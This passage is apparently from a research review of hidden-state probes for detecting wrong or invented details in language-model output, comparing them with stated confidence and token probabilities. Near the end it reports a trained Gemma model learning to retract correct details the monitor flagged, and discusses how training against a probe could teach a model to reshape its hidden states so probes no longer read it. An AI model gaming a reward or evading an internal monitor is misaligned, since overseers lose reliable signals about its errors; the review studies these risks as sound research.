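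Moving a threshold can't fix every failure of the output either. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin's AUROC in the 4B model fell to 0.03 in one arrangement, meaning the model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse.

#### What the answer itself gives away

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, a setting closer to most research on probes. They built a simple classifier from ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. When they judged correctness by matching keywords, the classifier did about as well as the probe on new kinds of arguments (0.870 compared with 0.856). When two other language models judged correctness strictly, the classifier did much better than the probe in the 4B model (0.947 compared with 0.818).

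The models often failed by writing fragments, which are obviously wrong. Keyword matching added to the problem by counting 15.7% of the answers as correct, compared with only 5.5% under strict judging. Labels like these depend partly on how an answer is worded, so a probe can appear to detect truth when it has learned to recognise wording.

Two other papers found a similar but less extreme pattern. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on written reasoning scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a text-only baseline. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the result, so the probe supplied some information that the text features lacked.

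*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in a model's reasoning, hidden states add little to a measure of question difficulty. They can still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which question difficulty can't do.

### Does the objection apply to factual recall?

The objection is strong against claims that a model knows more than its output shows, but weaker as a defence of asking the model how confident it is. A user who sees only the words "95% confident" can't see the logit margin. Moving a threshold also can't fix a stated confidence that barely ranks correct answers above wrong ones, such as Gemma 3 4B's in Cacioli's trivia tests.

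Probes also beat token probabilities in several comparisons, including Wang's on repeated answers and Sarfati and colleagues' on competition maths. The ten text features are less of a confound in short factual questions, where answers like "Portland" and "Chicago" look equally complete. The wording of the question is a bigger confound there. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a text classifier beat most of their probes on trivia.

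Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out* is harder to reconcile with the objection. Their classifier outperformed the model's output probabilities by an average of 40% in relative terms. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the probe's relative improvement over the margin was about 9% in the 0.6B model and 1% in the 8B model.

A badly placed threshold can't explain the larger gap, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how the answers rank. Differences in question difficulty can't explain it either, because Gekhman and colleagues compared only answers to the same question. In Villuri and colleagues' terms, the gap would count as partly concealed knowledge.

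However, some of the classifier's advantage could come from its labelled training data. For example, it might have learned which kinds of wrong answers the model tends to overrate. A second scorer trained on the same questions, but given only the text and output probabilities, would show how much of the advantage depends on access to hidden states.

The tasks differ too. When the model checks a logical conclusion, the prompt contains all the information it needs, and it only has to produce one of two words. When it recalls a person's spouse, it has to retrieve a fact from its parameters and choose among many names. A weak association with the right name could be detectable in the hidden states even though the model outputs a more common name. So both results could be right, because the hidden states may contain little information that is missing from the output in yes-or-no judgments about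 a supplied text, and more in factual recall.

### What a fair comparison needs

In comparing internal signals with stated confidence, giving every signal the same labelled data matters most. If researchers train a probe on thousands of answers labelled right or wrong, they should use the same answers to rescale stated confidence and to train a classifier on the output signals. Otherwise, if the probe does better, they can't tell whether the advantage comes from the hidden states or from the labels.

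The comparison should also include token probabilities and P(True), since developers who can read hidden states can read these too. It should also include two classifiers, one given only the question and the other only the visible answer. If the probe doesn't outperform these classifiers, it may be detecting difficult questions or badly formed answers.

Finally, the test should include questions from new domains, because users ask about things that are not in the training set. Wang's study used the same labels for the output signals and the probe, and the probe clearly outperformed them on repeated answers. But when Wang trained the probe on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the output signals, including ones that need no training.

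The maths test by Sarfati and colleagues also meets most of these conditions. It included token probabilities and rescaled stated confidence, and its contest problems came from different sources than the training problems. The probe still led in ranking on the contest problems, perhaps because both sets required similar skills. Neither study tests recall of stored facts, so neither shows which signal best detects invented ones.

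*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests recall on new sets of factual questions. Its probe was trained on 10,000 trivia questions and was substantially better calibrated than stated confidence across four benchmarks, three of which were not in its training data. The reported AUROC pools answers to all the questions. As the paper notes, this means a probe can score higher by separating questions the model can answer from those it can't.

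Developers can combine these signals. In Wang's tests, adding the output signals to the probe improved its AUROC in five of six cases, with the largest gain for Llama.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of the models in these comparisons have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The largest in the table, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 106 billion but uses only around 12 billion for each token. It is probably still much smaller than the leading models. The evidence on how a probe's advantage changes with model size is mixed. On the logic task, the advantage almost disappeared as size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In forecasting, the probe's lead in ranking was larger for GLM-4.5-Air than for the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, but the confidence intervals overlap.

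Several of these models reason in writing before they answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested two such models, Qwen3-14B and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral, using a probe on the hidden state after the reasoning, just before the answer. The probe was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, which suggests that long reasoning alone doesn't make stated confidence as reliable as a probe.

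Reasoning may not change a model's confidence much. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version of Eternis-Forecaster answer immediately, its stated confidence was close to what it reported after reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the confidence the model stated after reasoning. A developer could therefore use a probe to decide which questions the model should reason about at length.

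Goel and colleagues' test of a reasoning model is less informative because the experiment may have cut the reasoning off. Turning on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode left the detection of inserted errors unchanged, but the model then solved only 1.2% of the corrupted problems, compared with 27.9% without it. Its replies in reasoning mode averaged about 90 tokens, which is very short for written reasoning.

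Results from small models are therefore more useful for choosing which comparisons to run than for predicting the size of a probe's advantage in a leading model. Leading models may state their confidence more accurately, and some abstain on most questions they can't answer. Both would make a probe less useful on ordinary questions. But if leading models state most of their remaining errors with full confidence, output signals would do little to reveal them, and a probe could matter more.

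A linear probe adds only one multiplication of two vectors per answer, so computation is unlikely to be the obstacle to using one. Wang cites work in which developers already use probes to screen the traffic of deployed models for safety. But users of a commercial model can't read its hidden states, so only its developer could test whether a probe catches the answers the model invents.

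## Detecting invented details while text is being written

A trivia answer usually contains one fact, so one score for the whole answer is enough. A long answer about a court case or an illness can contain dozens of names, dates and figures, some right and some invented, and a reader needs to know which. Some fact-checking systems split the finished text into claims and search the web for each one. That is too slow to do while the model is writing, but a probe can score every token as it appears.

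### Labelling names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented details such as names, dates and citations. They chose details over whole claims because a name or date has a clear first and last token. A claim may be spread across a sentence, so a detector would have to wait for the sentence to end. Most false claims contain a wrong detail anyway, but some connect real things falsely. For example, "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real academy but may be untrue of the person. For these claims, the labels often cover the whole phrase.

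The researchers had several models write long answers about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, with as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the details, searched the web for evidence, and labeled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as invented, so a true but obscure detail could be counted as invented.

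A person independently checked 50 of the details and agreed with Claude on 84%. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the details it checked in unaltered text. It correctly labelled every inserted error it checked, and missed the rest because it didn't pick them out for checking. Because Claude also labelled the test data, the probes' scores measure agreement with Claude, and even a perfect detector would not get a perfect score.

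### The probe and its training

The probe gives each token i a probability of belonging to an invented detail:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the token's hidden state about 95% of the way through the layers, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Often only part of a detail is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the last two digits, and penalising the probe for low scores on "born in" would teach it the wrong thing. The training loss therefore has two parts:

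loss = (1 − ω) × Σ c_i × E(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ E(y_s, highest p_i in detail s)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over all details. The label y is 1 for invented and 0 otherwise, and E is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The weight c_i is 10 for tokens inside a detail and 1 elsewhere.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first, each token counts separately towards the loss. By the end, one high score within an invented detail is enough for a low loss, while all the tokens of a genuine detail must score low. Suppose the three tokens of an invented date score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Ignoring the weights, the loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71 if each token counts separately, and 0.11 if only the highest score counts.

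The researchers also trained a version with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The medical questions were not in the training data.

| Signal | AUROC, general questions | AUROC, medical questions | Invented details caught at 10% false alarms, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | 0.71 | 0.65 | 30% |
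| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 72% |

The researchers calculated semantic entropy by sampling ten continuations from just before each detail. This probably puts the method at a disadvantage in long text, where many different continuations can be true. For example, a model that knows the facts could continue "He was born in" with either a year or a town.

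Training probes on long text also helps. On Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes trained only on trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. When tested on trivia answers, the probes trained on long text had an AUROC less than 0.05 lower than those trained on trivia answers.

Adapters can make the model's writing worse. With the default training settings, GPT-4.1 rated the adapted Llama 3.1 8B above the original in only 34% of comparisons. A stronger penalty for changing the model's predictions raised this to 53%, while the AUROC for detection fell only from 0.894 to 0.890, still above the linear probe's 0.854. A developer can therefore keep most of the gain over the probe without making the model's writing worse.

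### Asking the model to check its own text

Obeso and colleagues also quoted sentences from a model's answer back to it and asked whether each contained a hallucination, yes or no. They used only sentences whose labelled details were all supported or all invented. The two Llama models had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long text, where probes with adapters did better on the same sentences.

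Labelled data doesn't explain the probes' lead here, because fine-tuning the models on up to 10,000 labelled examples to answer this question barely helped. But the question asks for a verdict, not a confidence figure, and results depended heavily on the wording. The 70-billion-parameter model also did substantially better than the 8-billion-parameter one, so the leading models may be much better at checking their own text.

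### A probe on one model can check another model's text

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters on each of five models, then tested each probe while its model read the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A model reading another model's answer has no access to that model's hidden states, so its probe can't be detecting that the other model was guessing.

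Part of the signal may come from the text itself, such as the formulaic wording of invented references. The reading model may also have learned the relevant facts and detect that a detail is wrong. This would explain why probes on larger models did better on text from every model, although larger models also had larger adapters, and why text from larger models was harder to check. Finally, Ashuach and colleagues found that models tend to lack the same facts, so a name that is unfamiliar to the model writing the text is probably unfamiliar to the model reading it.

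The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the baselines don't include a simple classifier trained on the text alone. The experiment does suggest that self-knowledge adds little to these probes. Even the small advantage on a model's own text could come from training each probe on that model's writing style.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested a harder task, finding the exact token where an invented detail begins. Mistral 7B wrote the text, and they compared detectors using its hidden states with detectors using those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that read the text. They scored the detectors by precision, the share of flags that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. The best SmolLM2 detector scored 0.242 and the best Mistral detector scored 0.221, while guessing would score 0.005. This is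 weak evidence that the reading model does better, because the test contained only 57 such tokens and two of the five detector designs favoured Mistral. But the results don't show an advantage for the writing model either. The answers came from a collection built around retrieved documents, where a model's knowledge of what it has memorised may matter less.

A company could check text from a closed model by having an open model read it. Baseten, which sells computing services for AI models, describes a linear probe of this kind on a model that did not write the text. This requires extra computation because the second model has to process every answer.

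### How many flags would be false

Suppose a model writes 1,000 details and invents 5% of them. A probe that catches 72% of invented details and flags 10% of genuine ones, like the best one on Llama 3.3 70B, would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Of the 131 flags, 95 are false, or 73%. In general, if b is the share of details that are invented, r the share of those that the probe catches, and f the share of genuine details that it flags:

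share of flags that are false = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + rb)

The AUROC doesn't depend on b, the share of details that are invented, so most flags can be false even when the AUROC is high. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, found no support for 23% of the details that Gemma 3 12B wrote when asked for as many specifics as possible. At that rate, 32% of the flags would be false. If a better model invented only 1% of its details, 93% of the flags would be false.

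These flags can still help decide which details to check. A search tool that looked up only the 131 flagged details would find 36 of the 50 inventions with about an eighth of the work of checking every detail. The flags are less suitable for showing to readers, because most of the warnings would be false and 14 invented details would go unmarked. A system also couldn't reasonably withhold a long answer because of one flag, since an answer with 60 genuine details would have a 99.8% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

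### Stopping when a score is high

Withholding an answer is more practical when the answer is short. Obeso and colleagues gave models the SimpleQA questions and replaced an answer with an abstention whenever any of its tokens scored above 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B as shares of all questions, calculated from the published figures.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
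| Without the probe | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| With the probe | 10% | 9% | 81% |

Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 28% to 50%. The probe removed about 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the right ones. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, the net score would rise from −34 to about zero, which a model could also get by never answering. The researchers conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production.

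### Later probe designs

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and trained it for Qwen2.5-7B on Obeso and colleagues' data. They report an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. But their AUROC and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a labelling mistake. At a 10% false alarm rate, the network caught 70% of invented details and the linear probe caught 69%, so the practical gain looks small.

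*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) identifies a weakness in the usual way of scoring each step of long written reasoning, which is to add up the hidden states so far. Each new step changes the total less than the last, so an error late in the reasoning would hardly affect it. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines token probabilities with signals from the text, and notes that hidden-state probes score lower when locating individual tokens than when judging a whole response.

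Published scores may also overstate progress. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that much of the reported improvement in detecting hallucinations comes from flaws in the benchmarks.

### Probes as a training reward

A probe could also help train a model to invent fewer details. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, requires a grade for every attempt, and grading facts with web searches is expensive. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire estimate that grading with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cost about $344,000 over 300 training steps. Grading with probes cost about $3,800, but that excludes the cost of training the probes, for which Gemini first had to check about 5 million details.

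The system uses one probe on Gemma 3 12B to mark where each detail begins and ends, and another to estimate whether the detail is invented. If the estimate reaches 0.7, the system asks Gemma in a separate prompt whether to keep, retract or correct the detail. Further probes grade the retraction or correction, and their scores are the main part of the training reward. After training, the system can sample 32 replies, use the probes to choose one, and insert it after the detail. The original error stays in the text, followed by something like "actually, let me check that".

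The headline result is a 58% reduction in invented details. The counts below are calculated from the full results.

| | Invented details per text | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| After training, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35% |
| Leaving out details successfully corrected or retracted | 7.4 | 13% |

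Most of the reduction comes from inserting the corrections, which makes Gemma invent fewer details in the text that follows. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original Gemma already achieved a reduction of about 31% without any training. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final texts, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes.

The insertions sometimes backfire. In one text about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, Gemma made a valid correction, then wrote that it had never heard of the case, and then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written. About 3% of texts derailed in this way.

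A less visible problem is that training made Gemma more likely to abandon genuine details that the monitor flags by mistake. The original Gemma kept 29–44% of these, depending on the run, but the trained model kept almost none. Keeping a detail earned no reward, even if it was correct, so Gemma learned to give up whatever the monitor flagged.

This did little harm in the experiment, where about a quarter of the details were invented and the monitor wrongly flagged only about 1.3 details per text. If only 5% were invented and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 30 inventions and 25 genuine details per 1,000 details. The trained model would successfully correct or retract about 17 of the inventions, but it would also withdraw or change nearly all of the 25 genuine details. A developer would then need to set a stricter threshold for flagging or reward the model for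 standing by correct details.

The study also compared the probes with Gemma's ratings of its own replies. The original Gemma wrote 256 replies for each detail that the monitor caught. The reply chosen using the probes dealt with the error in 34% of cases, compared with 22% for the reply chosen using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own ratings made it invent more details.

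### Whether the probe stays valid

If the probes used the hidden states of the model being trained, rewarding high probe scores could teach the model to raise its scores by changing those states, without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's replies, so the trained model could increase its reward only by writing different text.

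They then tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states. Choosing among 32 replies this way dealt with about 55% of the errors that the monitor caught, the same as when the probes read the frozen copy. The monitor caught about 61% of invented details after training, compared with 62% before. The probes still worked after 360 steps of training, but this was a mild test because training had not rewarded the model for changing its hidden states. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might give a different result, and Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* announcement calls the finding only a first data point.

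Some safety researchers object to the whole approach. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* sets out the concern that training against any tool for reading a model's internals eventually makes the tool useless. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that the danger is greater when developers keep retraining the probe during training, because this could push the model towards hidden states that no probe can easily read. If they freeze the probe instead, they could probably train a new one afterwards. The Gemma results fit that reply but don't settle the argument, which also concerns probes for deception, whose failure would matter more.

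### Costs and use in products

A developer needs labels as well as access to the model's weights. For three of their models, Obeso and colleagues used only 2,000 labelled answers each and still reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 with adapters. Developers can also reuse labelled text from another model. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on text by Llama 3.1 8B as on Mistral's own. Developers still have to train a separate probe for each model, because a direction in one model's hidden states means nothing in another's. If they train the same model further, the old probe may still work, as it did for Gemma, but they would have to check.

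No laboratory seems to have publicly reported using a hidden-state probe to catch invented details in a product, though companies don't always disclose such systems. Goodfire's *Large Language Models* page lists the 58% reduction as research. The closest cases differ in what they detect or how they detect it. Goodfire announced in October 2025 that it had put probes into production with the Japanese company Rakuten, but those probes detect personal data. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, offers a detector called HaluGate for production use. HaluGate first uses a separate text classifier to decide whether a question needs fact-checking, then looks for unsupported tokens in the answer. The second step takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of supporting documents and 365 milliseconds with 16,000.
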